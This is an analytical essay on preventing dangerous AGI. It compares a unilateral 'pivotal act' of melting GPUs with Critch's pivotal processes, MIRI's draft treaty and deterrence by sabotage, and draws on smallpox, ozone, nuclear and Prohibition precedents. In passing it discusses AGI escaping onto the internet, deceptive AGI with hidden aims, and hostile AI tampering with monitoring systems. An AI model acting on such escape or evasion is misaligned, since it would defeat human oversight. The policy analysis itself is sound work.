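One commenter suggested giving the machines a timer. They might stop automatically after 20 years, so nobody would need to hold a key to shut them off, and people would know when the ban would end. But the operators would have to guess in advance how long alignment research would take. If they guessed too low, the ban would end with the problem unsolved, when a dangerous AI would need far fewer chips than before.

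## One team acting alone, or many acting by agreement

A lasting ban on AI chips needs somebody to run it. Some people would object to the ban no matter who ran it, because it restricts what everyone else may do with a computer. Others object mainly to a private team imposing it by force, and might accept much the same restriction from governments that had agreed to it. In two 2022 essays, Andrew Critch mostly makes the second objection.

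### Harm done by the intention alone

Critch's first essay is about people who want a team with a safe AGI to shut down its rivals by force. He counts violating other people's property or the norms of public communication as force, along with threatening to do so, so the act need not injure anyone. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously defended the idea when he pressed them, and more who joked about it. He was glad that the leading laboratories of the time, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to share it.

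Critch agrees with these people and Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if other projects continue. He rejects their conclusion that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy the others' hardware. He argues that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first, and can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. The outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to stop the other projects alone.

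Most of Critch's case concerns the years before anyone has an AGI. A lab that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world. Critch expects them to have trouble working with other institutions, and later with one another, as new employees bring different opinions. If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, which makes rash decisions likely. In his second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of such a company would have to worry that an employee willing to break the law for the greater good might steal the AGI and use it against the company.

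Competitors would hear of the plan too, because employees change jobs and talk. A laboratory that expected a rival to destroy its computers would have a strong reason to build AGI first, even if that made it less safe. This could happen even if the act failed or was never attempted. Several laboratories might make the same plan and frighten one another, although at most one could carry it out.

Critch gives no historical cases, so his claims about how organisations behave are predictions. One commenter thought the intention to carry out a pivotal act would hardly matter, because AI companies already have more than enough reasons to race.

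### A race between two developers

*Claim*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple game to show how a credible plan for a pivotal act could encourage a race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either races, the resulting AI causes an existential catastrophe with probability p, which gives both developers −1. Otherwise, the first to build friendly AI gets u₁ and the other gets a smaller amount, u₂. When both race, each is equally likely to be first, so each one's expected payoff without a catastrophe is the average of u₁ and u₂.

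If the winner can immediately take control of all other AI development, as a pivotal act would allow, the world runs the risk only once, even when both developers race. If the winner can't, the other developer finishes its own AI and the world runs the risk twice.

Suppose u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.5 and p = 0.6. With a pivotal act, a developer who races against a racing rival can expect

0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 = −0.30

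and one who holds back while the rival races can expect

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.40.

Without a pivotal act, both AIs have to turn out safe. The chance of that is 0.4², or 0.16, so racing against a racing rival is worth

0.16 × 0.75 − 0.84 = −0.72.

| What a developer does | What the rival does | Payoff if the winner can stop the loser | Payoff if the winner can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | −0.30 | −0.72 |
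| Holds back | Races | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Races | Holds back | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |

If the winner can't stop the loser, each developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the winner can stop the loser, each developer does better by racing if its rival races and holding back otherwise. With these numbers, a developer should race if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. A credible plan for a pivotal act can therefore lead developers to race because they distrust each other, which supports Critch.

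But if both developers race, a pivotal act also lowers the chance of catastrophe in the model from 84% to 60%. Someone who agrees with the commenter that companies will race anyway should therefore want the winner to be able to stop the loser. This disagreement can't be settled with the model, because it depends on what real companies would do.

Developers must also believe the danger is large. With the same u₁ and u₂, a developer who estimates p at below one half gains by racing against a rival who holds back. One who estimates it at below about 14% gains by racing in every case, with or without a pivotal act. The plan therefore changes developers' behaviour more when they think the danger is large.

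When the winner can stop the loser, a developer whose rival is racing does best to race too, even if u₁ is only slightly larger than u₂. The reason to race disappears only if the developers don't care at all who wins. Another commenter hoped for something like this, arguing that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to build the decisive AGI. Soares has also said that it should not matter which team does the job properly. But each team would have to believe that its rivals are good and would do the job properly, and an American company may find that hard to believe about a Chinese one.

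### Who should be able to switch off the hardware

Critch thinks society should develop the power to disable AI hardware in emergencies, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly. He calls this Idea A, and prefers disabling hardware to bombs or mass brainwashing because it would do less collateral damage. He rejects Idea B, that AGI companies should be the ones planning to develop this power. Many people would let a fire brigade demolish a house to stop a fire from spreading, but would not let a rival builder do it.

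He also has a technical reason. Invading other people's property is already dangerous when humans do it, and using an AGI to plan or perform the invasion adds the risk that the AGI is deceptive or has aims its makers failed to notice.

In his second essay, Critch calls a large change for the better a "pivotal outcome" and distinguishes two ways of reaching it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. Critch thinks a process is safer because it can happen piecemeal, as Popper wanted reforms to happen. He also thinks it is more practical, because nobody would alarm everyone else by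 planning to change the world alone. He does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

Yudkowsky answered by asking Critch how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the system would monitor every computer, what it would do to countries that refused, and who would control its weapons. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He added that a proposal can easily sound milder when its author leaves the details vague, and that nobody can tell whether Critch's is milder until Critch supplies them.

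Other readers tried to supply some. One, who builds hardware and software systems for a living, asked what would happen if the devices were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. Another pointed out that detection would be difficult. An inaccurate system would either shut down ordinary computers or miss rogue AIs. Even an accurate one would need constant updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, and those updates would give a hostile AI more chances to tamper with it.

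Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work among many institutions does not remove the need to monitor computers. But calling the system a "dictatorship" assumes that it must cover countries that refuse it. If each country could switch off equipment on its own territory, under its own laws, and the others could tolerate a few holdouts, nobody would be dictating to the world. If a single AI anywhere could kill everyone, the others could not tolerate even one holdout, and somebody would have to force that country to take part. So how much Critch's process differs from a pivotal act depends partly on how dangerous one uncooperative country would be.

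A defender of pivotal acts agreed that people should look for something less destructive and easier to align than melting all GPUs, and should choose a process if that turned out to be best. But the defender did not want to rule out single acts in advance, because extra steps and participants can hide the flaws in a plan and slow down the most careful developers while others catch up. The defender also distinguished the harm an actor causes from the harm that follows its decision. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented the harm that faulty tests might have done, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to act may avoid causing harm itself without making anyone safer.

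### Wentworth's virus

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Critch had compared the options unfairly by listing the problems with one team acting alone without showing that persuading the major governments to act together would be any easier. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act itself and ignoring the effects of intending it beforehand. Wentworth answered, without giving a calculation, that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold, even allowing for the hostility it would cause.

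Wentworth's evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote that governments have seen the danger demonstrated and have plenty of ideas for regulation, but the world has not banned the research. He considered AI a harder case, because its problems are less visible and companies have far more money at stake. About a year later, he conceded that he had been somewhat too pessimistic, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work. He still did not expect a ban.

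A critic compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth suggested comparing it instead to a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He said somebody should obviously release such a virus if it worked as advertised, because official approval would take at least ten years and many people would die of viral diseases in the meantime.

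Wentworth's example shows that waiting for consent can cost lives, and many people would probably hesitate to condemn whoever released the virus. But it differs from melting GPUs in ways that make consent seem less important than it is. The virus benefits everyone it infects and takes nothing away, while melting the chips would destroy people's property and interrupt services they rely on. Immunity would also last without enforcement. And he stipulates that the virus is harmless. In real life, outside review before release would be one of the few protections against a mistake, and releasing the virus secretly would remove that protection.

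Wentworth sometimes advises people to see themselves as villains, because he believes people who try to be good often copy the foolish choices of fictional heroes. Critch treats the same attitude as a reason not to hire someone. A lab can benefit from people who ignore convention when they judge a plan, but it also has to trust them with the AGI.

Another commenter described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person who could build an unlimited AI in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no AI. Any realistic plan would need some of both, with more of one making up for less of the other. Critch liked this description. It may also explain why he and Wentworth disagree, since Wentworth expects political ability to be much scarcer.

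### Whether a government would seize the team

A team that acted without political support would still have to deal with governments afterwards. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo, one reader asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government to back the team that melted the GPUs. Otherwise, the reader thought, the nearest authority would arrest the team's members, confiscate the AGI and force them to use it for something else.

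Yudkowsky repeated that the example was unrealistic and that nobody should do it. He agreed that any pivotal act would involve a social problem as well as the alignment problem. He said he did not know how to solve the social problem, but it looked much less impossible to him than alignment. He could at least imagine Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

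The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough, because several larger governments would be tempted to take the AGI, and Singapore would be under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying so much of other people's property without their consent. Someone replied that few countries would threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth. The reader also worried that researchers might one day solve alignment and still fail because nobody had worked on the politics.

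In the discussion of Critch's first essay, the hardware and software engineer doubted that a team could even keep its preparations secret. An AGI might design new machines quickly, but people would still have to build factories, order parts and test everything. That could take years and involve many suppliers, which would give a government plenty of time to notice.

If these objections are right, a team needs more than cleverness and speed to succeed. It needs either the protection of a powerful state or enough force to resist every powerful state. If a state protects the team, the act becomes that state's foreign policy decision. A team with enough force to resist them all would be limited only by its own promise to interfere with nothing except GPUs. Neither case looks like a small technical intervention that leaves politics to other people.

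### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's staff once hoped that a small team with an aligned AGI would end the acute risk period. They now put policy first, and want governments to agree to halt the most dangerous AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI staff set out what such an agreement might contain (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

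They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition open to every country. The coalition would mainly limit AI training, measured by the total number of calculations performed.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new AI with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of an AI from before the agreement, with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Training a new AI with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
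| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a facility that inspectors monitor |

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small unmonitored group of chips could hardly break the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are guesses, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI.

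Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI services. Some would have to move small groups of chips to a larger data centre and use them over the internet. Inspectors would monitor the data centres continuously, using cameras, measuring electricity use and checking what the chips had calculated. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training in the monitored range. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

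Scher and colleagues, specialists at MIRI, also considered a negotiated version of the GPU example, in which countries would agree to destroy the chips. Without chips or the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to stop it. They concluded that this advantage was not clearly worth losing everything people use the chips for, and chose a milder approach.

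The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better software weakens any fixed limit on hardware. If software kept improving at its past rate, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to one after about two and a half years. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it necessary. They also think it looks feasible, because they estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff.

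Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, running an existing AI would mostly remain legal. This made sense in August 2025, when existing systems were not clearly able to do much to advance AI research by themselves. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues warned that such systems would require controls on running AIs as well as training them, so a treaty signed today would probably have to be more intrusive than their draft.

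### How much consent the draft contains

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. As a last resort, a member could use sabotage or military force to stop someone from building superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined the coalition. The member would have to limit harm to civilians, explain its action publicly and stop once the danger was over, and the coalition's governing council would review what it had done. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The plan therefore still allows members to destroy AI chips by force, as a penalty imposed on particular sites.

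The council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could block a decision, and together they could amend the agreement. Other countries in the agreement could make recommendations, but the council would not have to accept them. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still use force.

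Most countries would therefore have much less choice than the word "agreement" suggests, since they could only join on terms that two others controlled or do without AI chips. Scher and colleagues reply that a real treaty would be negotiated and that other powerful countries might get seats on the council. They accept that governments could misuse the monitoring, but consider the present course worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

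Yudkowsky's question about who would force unwilling countries to cooperate thus applies to his own institute's proposal. Its staff have at least answered it openly, in a draft that names the authority, lists its powers and describes how members can complain about them. People can argue with each of these choices before any government signs.

### Many actors without an agreement

Several states can also restrain one another without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation in which any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so none tries. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The rivals have reason to act whether they expect the project to succeed or fail, since a state that controlled a superintelligence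 would have them at its mercy, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone, including them.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want states to make it more stable by telling one another clearly what would provoke a response, building data centres far from cities, and letting others see what happens inside them. They also want states to track AI chips to keep them away from terrorists.

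Under this arrangement nobody melts all the GPUs, and states can keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armies. If a threat works, nothing is destroyed. Dividing the power among several states also prevents any one of them from ruling the rest. But each government still decides for itself which foreign projects are too dangerous, and the people who depend on those projects have no say.

Hendrycks and colleagues class the technical work of preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" problem, one with clear limits and a clear test of success. They class deciding what should provoke an attack, and making rivals understand that decision, as "wicked" problems, which change with every attempt to solve them. People who imagine a single team melting the chips tend to concentrate on the tame problem.

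*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the safer threats may stop working. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, governments could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The inspections in MIRI's draft would partly remedy this, because a government that can see inside a rival's data centre is less likely to attack it on a mistaken suspicion. But inspections require the rival's permission, so deterrence probably works best when the states already agree on a lot.

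### Where talks stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and suggested starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. A year later, governments were still at about that stage. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

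Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it. MIRI's draft depends on those two countries more than on all the others. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain also plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

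None of these initiatives would ban large training runs or put the world's AI chips under inspection, so Wentworth's doubts about worldwide agreement still have some force. But governments now discuss the subject far more seriously than they did when he expressed those doubts.

### What agreement changes

| | One team melts the chips | MIRI's draft treaty | Threatened sabotage between states |
|---|---|---|---|
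| Who decides | The team | The United States and China, for countries that join | Each powerful state for itself |
| What happens to the chips | The team destroys them | Owners keep them under supervision | Owners keep them unless a rival attacks |
| Who can correct a mistake | The team, if it stays in control | The council, which can change the limits | Governments, by negotiation or by backing down |
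| What has to continue | Keeping people from rebuilding | Inspections and limits on research | Spying and credible threats |

Agreement makes the largest difference to legitimacy. Parliaments and courts can hold governments to account for signing a treaty, and where citizens can vote, they can remove the leaders who signed it. Chip owners may also have a right to compensation. Scher and colleagues note that the US constitution would require the government to compensate owners if it took private chips for a public purpose. If a secret team melted the chips, the owners would have no one to claim compensation from.

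Agreement also makes mistakes easier to correct. Under the draft, officials could allow a larger training run for medical research, lower a limit that had become too generous, or raise one that was doing needless harm. Members would meet every three years to review the whole arrangement. The operators in the GPU example could make exceptions too if they stayed in charge, but nobody else could force them to. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, so people can find some of its faults before it takes effect.

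Even with agreement, the intervention is large. The draft would affect everyone who trains large AIs or owns many chips, in every country, and would stop a whole field of research. It would disrupt daily life much less than melting the chips because existing services would continue. But that difference comes from sparing the hardware, which a team acting alone could in principle do too.

Agreement does not reduce the monitoring either. The draft needs inspectors because the chips survive and their owners might misuse them, whereas a team that had destroyed every chip would at first need to watch only for new ones. A treaty does better on premise 5 of the argument for pure prevention, since more people take part in later decisions, but it does not satisfy premise 4 at all, because it is meant to last as long as the danger does. Critch could welcome such a treaty as a version of his pivotal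 process. Someone who objects to any worldwide authority over computers would have almost as much reason to oppose the treaty as the team.

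## What worldwide prevention has required in practice

Governments have already attempted worldwide prevention through smallpox eradication, the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nuclear inspections. These cases can test some critics' claim that any intervention of this size redesigns society. Prohibition in the United States applied to only one country, but it shows what can happen when a government bans something that millions of people want. None of these cases involved a small group acting alone and by surprise, as the operators would in the GPU example, which Yudkowsky does not advocate.

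### Smallpox eradication, 1967 to 1980

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization (WHO) that all countries work together to eradicate smallpox. About 60% of the world's population then lived in places where the disease was endemic. WHO's member states approved the idea a year later and began an intensified campaign in 1967, when smallpox still killed perhaps two million people a year. The aim was very narrow for a worldwide campaign. Its managers wanted to stop one virus from circulating and had no plan for how people should live afterwards.

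Smallpox infects only humans and its symptoms are easy to see, so health workers could search for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each one. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost $23 million a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *How do we know*. International donors paid $98 million in total and the affected countries paid $200 million, according to *Aid works*. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, WHO's official history, reports that the available funds often covered only a few months of work.

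The smallpox eradication campaign needed the continuing consent of national governments. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, used unpublished WHO papers to study how the campaign worked in South Asia. WHO staff needed permission from national governments to enter a country, and more permits to visit sensitive border areas. India admitted foreign epidemiologists only if they worked in teams of mixed nationality. WHO's regional offices questioned instructions from Geneva, and some health officials tried to block the programme because they thought eradication was impossible and a waste of money. Field workers succeeded largely by adapting the plans to local conditions, using the kind of knowledge that Scott's planners ignored.

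Some vaccinators also used force. Bhattacharya found that this was the exception, but that WHO staff planned forcible vaccination campaigns with politicians, police and soldiers. Almost everyone involved played down this cooperation once the disease was gone. Nepali Times reports that health officials arrived at a tribal family's house in Bihar with police in 1975. The article quotes the historian Randall Packard, who noticed a tendency among aid workers to see themselves as "empowered to do whatever it takes to fulfill their mission". Resentment of the coercion may have made people less willing to accept later vaccination campaigns. These workers had a good cause, a single goal and a deadline, which led some of them to override other people's wishes. A team trying to prevent extinction would be more strongly tempted to do the same.

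The campaign's focus on smallpox alone also caused difficulties. During a cholera epidemic in Bangladesh, villagers could not understand why the vaccinators offered no help with cholera. Managers later gave smallpox workers other jobs, such as surveys of clean water and child deaths, partly to keep them motivated as cases became rare. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes both episodes, and notes that an organiser in Nigeria thought people accepted vaccination more because they trusted their own leaders than because of what the vaccinators told them. Wentworth's imaginary virus, which immunises everybody without their consent, would make all of this work unnecessary.

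Very little control over smallpox remains today. *Smallpox Eradication and Storage* recounts that WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to one of two reference laboratories. WHO had good reason to worry about samples kept elsewhere, since in 1978 a British medical photographer who worked near a smallpox laboratory caught the disease and died, according to Medical Xpress (2020). One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold the virus, and governments still disagree about whether to destroy it. WHO oversees research on the live virus. Countries have stopped vaccinating the general public against smallpox, so the eradication project left most people with fewer medical obligations than before.

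### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs and similar chemicals. Every country has since ratified it, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) notes.

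To encourage countries to join, the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply and money from a fund that richer countries paid into, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Officials mainly had to monitor a limited number of chemical plants and the traders who bought from them. Chemical companies developed substitutes, so most families noticed at most that their next refrigerator contained a different gas. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reports that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

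Even so, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it. Countries report their own production, and by 2006 they were reporting almost none. But since 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast as in the decade before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 than usual now also contained more of other industrial gases, and winds had carried that air from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, though changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the increase.

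Other researchers traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and tightened enforcement, although they found only small amounts of illegal production. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions fell by about 26% in a single year, back to roughly their level before the increase, and gave enforcement in China and elsewhere as the likely reason. So the system worked, and no country had to send soldiers or inspectors into another. But scientists took more than five years to find and report the violation, and they still don't know how much CFC-11 the factories made. Much of it is probably inside foam in buildings and will leak out for decades.

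The treaty also sets no limit on banned chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because experts in the 1990s expected this use to decline and only about 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% typically escapes. It estimates that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes from 2066 to 2073. Some of the growth comes from replacing earlier substitutes. Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, gases that turned out to warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs too. Manufacturers now use a banned chemical to make the replacements for HFCs.

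Governments can still close this gap by amending the protocol, which they have done several times. Nobody could make such a change to a machine that enforced one fixed rule about GPUs.

It is also hard to tell from year to year how well the ban is working. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole among the weakest since 1992. A year later, NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reported the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. Its scientists blamed unusual weather, still expected the ozone layer to recover this century, and calculated that the hole would have been even larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. This calculation depended on decades of measurements, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO fears losing the ability to track the recovery. A ban on AI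 chips would be much harder to assess, because if nobody built a dangerous AGI, people could not easily tell whether the ban had prevented it or the danger had been smaller than Yudkowsky thought.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is meant to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. The more than 180 other members have promised never to acquire any. In exchange, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five have promised to negotiate about disarmament. Almost every government has agreed to these terms, even though they treat countries unequally.

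Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, put seals on containers, and leave cameras running between visits. They cover roughly 1,300 facilities and other sites and carry out about 3,000 inspections a year, with no planned end. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme partly at sites it had not declared. The agency responded in 1997 with a stricter model agreement, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. Many countries have accepted it.

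Governments have used much more coercion to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than they did to protect the ozone layer. They have imposed economic sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they wrongly believed it still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The war killed well over 100,000 people.

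In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Historians disagree about how much of this restraint the treaty explains, since many countries could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

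The safeguards have not redesigned the societies that accept them. Member countries have kept very different governments and economies, and most of their citizens will never meet an inspector. But the treaty has created a permanent inspectorate and a lasting division between countries that are allowed nuclear weapons and the rest.

### Prohibition in the United States, 1920 to 1933

Supporters of Prohibition wanted to end drunkenness and the poverty and violence that went with it. Their constitutional amendment had strong formal consent, with more than two thirds of both houses of Congress voting for it and 46 of the 48 states ratifying it. The amendment banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks but not drinking them, so Americans could legally finish whatever they had at home.

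The federal government began enforcing Prohibition with about 1,500 agents in a country of more than 100 million people. They had to watch borders, coastlines, warehouses, restaurants and farms. They also had to police the exemptions, which let doctors prescribe whiskey, clergy buy wine for religious services, and factories use industrial alcohol. Criminals stole the industrial alcohol and sold it as drink, even though manufacturers had to add poison to it. When officials ordered stronger poisons in the late 1920s, the thefts continued and more people died. Some estimates put the deaths over the whole period in the thousands.

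Enforcement became harsher as the law failed. In 1928 the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to tap a bootlegger's telephone without a warrant, and a year later Congress raised the maximum sentence for many first offences to five years in prison. Gangs grew rich on the trade and bribed police officers and politicians. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption at first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to between 60% and 70% within several years.

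Prohibition reduced drinking, but it also changed policing, crime and the everyday habits of people who had never broken a law. That makes it the most burdensome of the four projects within the territory it covered. The institutions that adopted it survived, and the public could use them to end it. Congress proposed a repeal amendment in February 1933, and the states had ratified it by December.

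### The four cases beside the GPU example

The comparison with GPUs in the table is this report's own and uses the four criteria from the discussion of social engineering. Bhattacharya, Montzka and colleagues, and Reimann and colleagues were not writing about AI.

| Project | Scale | Consent | Reversibility | Continuing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Health services and the people they vaccinated, across the affected countries | Governments agreed, but vaccinators forced some individuals | Two laboratories still have the virus, but hardly anyone would want it to return | Supervision of two laboratories and a watch for new cases |
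| Montreal Protocol | Chemical companies and the industries they supply, worldwide | Every government | Companies could make CFCs again, but the ozone layer takes decades to recover | Production reports, air measurements and national enforcement |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear facilities in most countries that have them | Almost every government, on unequal terms | A country can leave after three months' notice, but may face sanctions or attack | Permanent inspections, export controls and sometimes force |
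| US Prohibition | Sellers and drinkers of alcohol in one country | Congress and 46 states, though many citizens objected | Voters' representatives repealed it after nearly 14 years | Agents, police and courts throughout the country |
| Melting all GPUs | Everyone who relies on the chips, in every country | Nobody outside the group that acts | Factories could replace the chips in roughly two years if the operators allowed it | Policing of new chips, which has to become stricter as software improves |

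Smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol were both worldwide, and neither gave anyone the power to decide how other people should live. The strongest version of the critics' claim, that any worldwide preventive project redesigns society, is therefore false. But governments agreed to both projects, and officials could change the plans when something went wrong. A defender of melting GPUs can use these cases to show that global prevention can interfere little with how people live, but not that this remains true when a small group imposes it.

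### What makes a ban light or heavy

The availability of a substitute explains much of the difference between CFCs and alcohol. Refrigerator owners did not care which gas kept their food cold, but drinkers wanted alcohol itself, and the weak beer that remained legal was a poor replacement. Like refrigerator owners, most people who use AI chips want what the product does for them, so they might accept a different chip that did the same work but could not train a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's later variant of the example, in which the chips survive but can no longer train AI, would supply something like this. Nobody has yet shown how to build such a chip with a limit its owner could not get around. Ordinary processors are a substitute for some purposes but too slow for many others.

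Demand determines how many people will break the rule and how much they will pay others to help them, and demand for AI chips is already enormous. Nobody wanted smallpox, so the vaccinators had to overcome distrust of the vaccine but did not face a black market in the disease. Few governments wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to suffer sanctions for them. Far more people wanted alcohol, and they supported an illegal industry.

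Prevention is also harder when people can make the thing in secret. Smallpox shows on its victims' faces. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists in Hawaii could find evidence of factories in Asia. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves traces that inspectors can detect. But anybody can make alcohol at home with sugar and yeast. New AI chips are much more like enriched uranium than alcohol. Very few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines they use to print the finest patterns. But chips that already exist are small and easy to hide, and training an AI releases no gas that scientists could measure from another continent.

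A ban on AI chips would at first have some of the advantages of nuclear safeguards, since officials could concentrate on factories and large data centres. But it would come to resemble Prohibition if better software made ordinary computers dangerous and officials had to search people's homes.

The projects also differ in how many violations they could tolerate. Illegal CFC-11 did harm in proportion to the amount that escaped, so governments could discover it after five years and still protect most of the ozone layer's recovery. A missed smallpox outbreak was more dangerous because it could spread, but vaccinators could still contain it. If Yudkowsky is right, a single unsafe AGI would kill everyone, and nobody could correct the failure. Many people consider the nuclear non-proliferation treaty a success even though four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons today. In his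 view, an AGI ban with that record would be a catastrophe.

This means a GPU ban would need more intrusive enforcement than the physical features of GPUs suggest. A government that cannot tolerate a single violation has a reason to search everywhere and to strike on weak evidence, while one that can tolerate a few can leave most people alone. The invasion of Iraq shows how much harm can follow when the evidence is wrong. Someone who thinks a dangerous AGI would cause serious but limited damage can accept a much less strict ban, with more violations.

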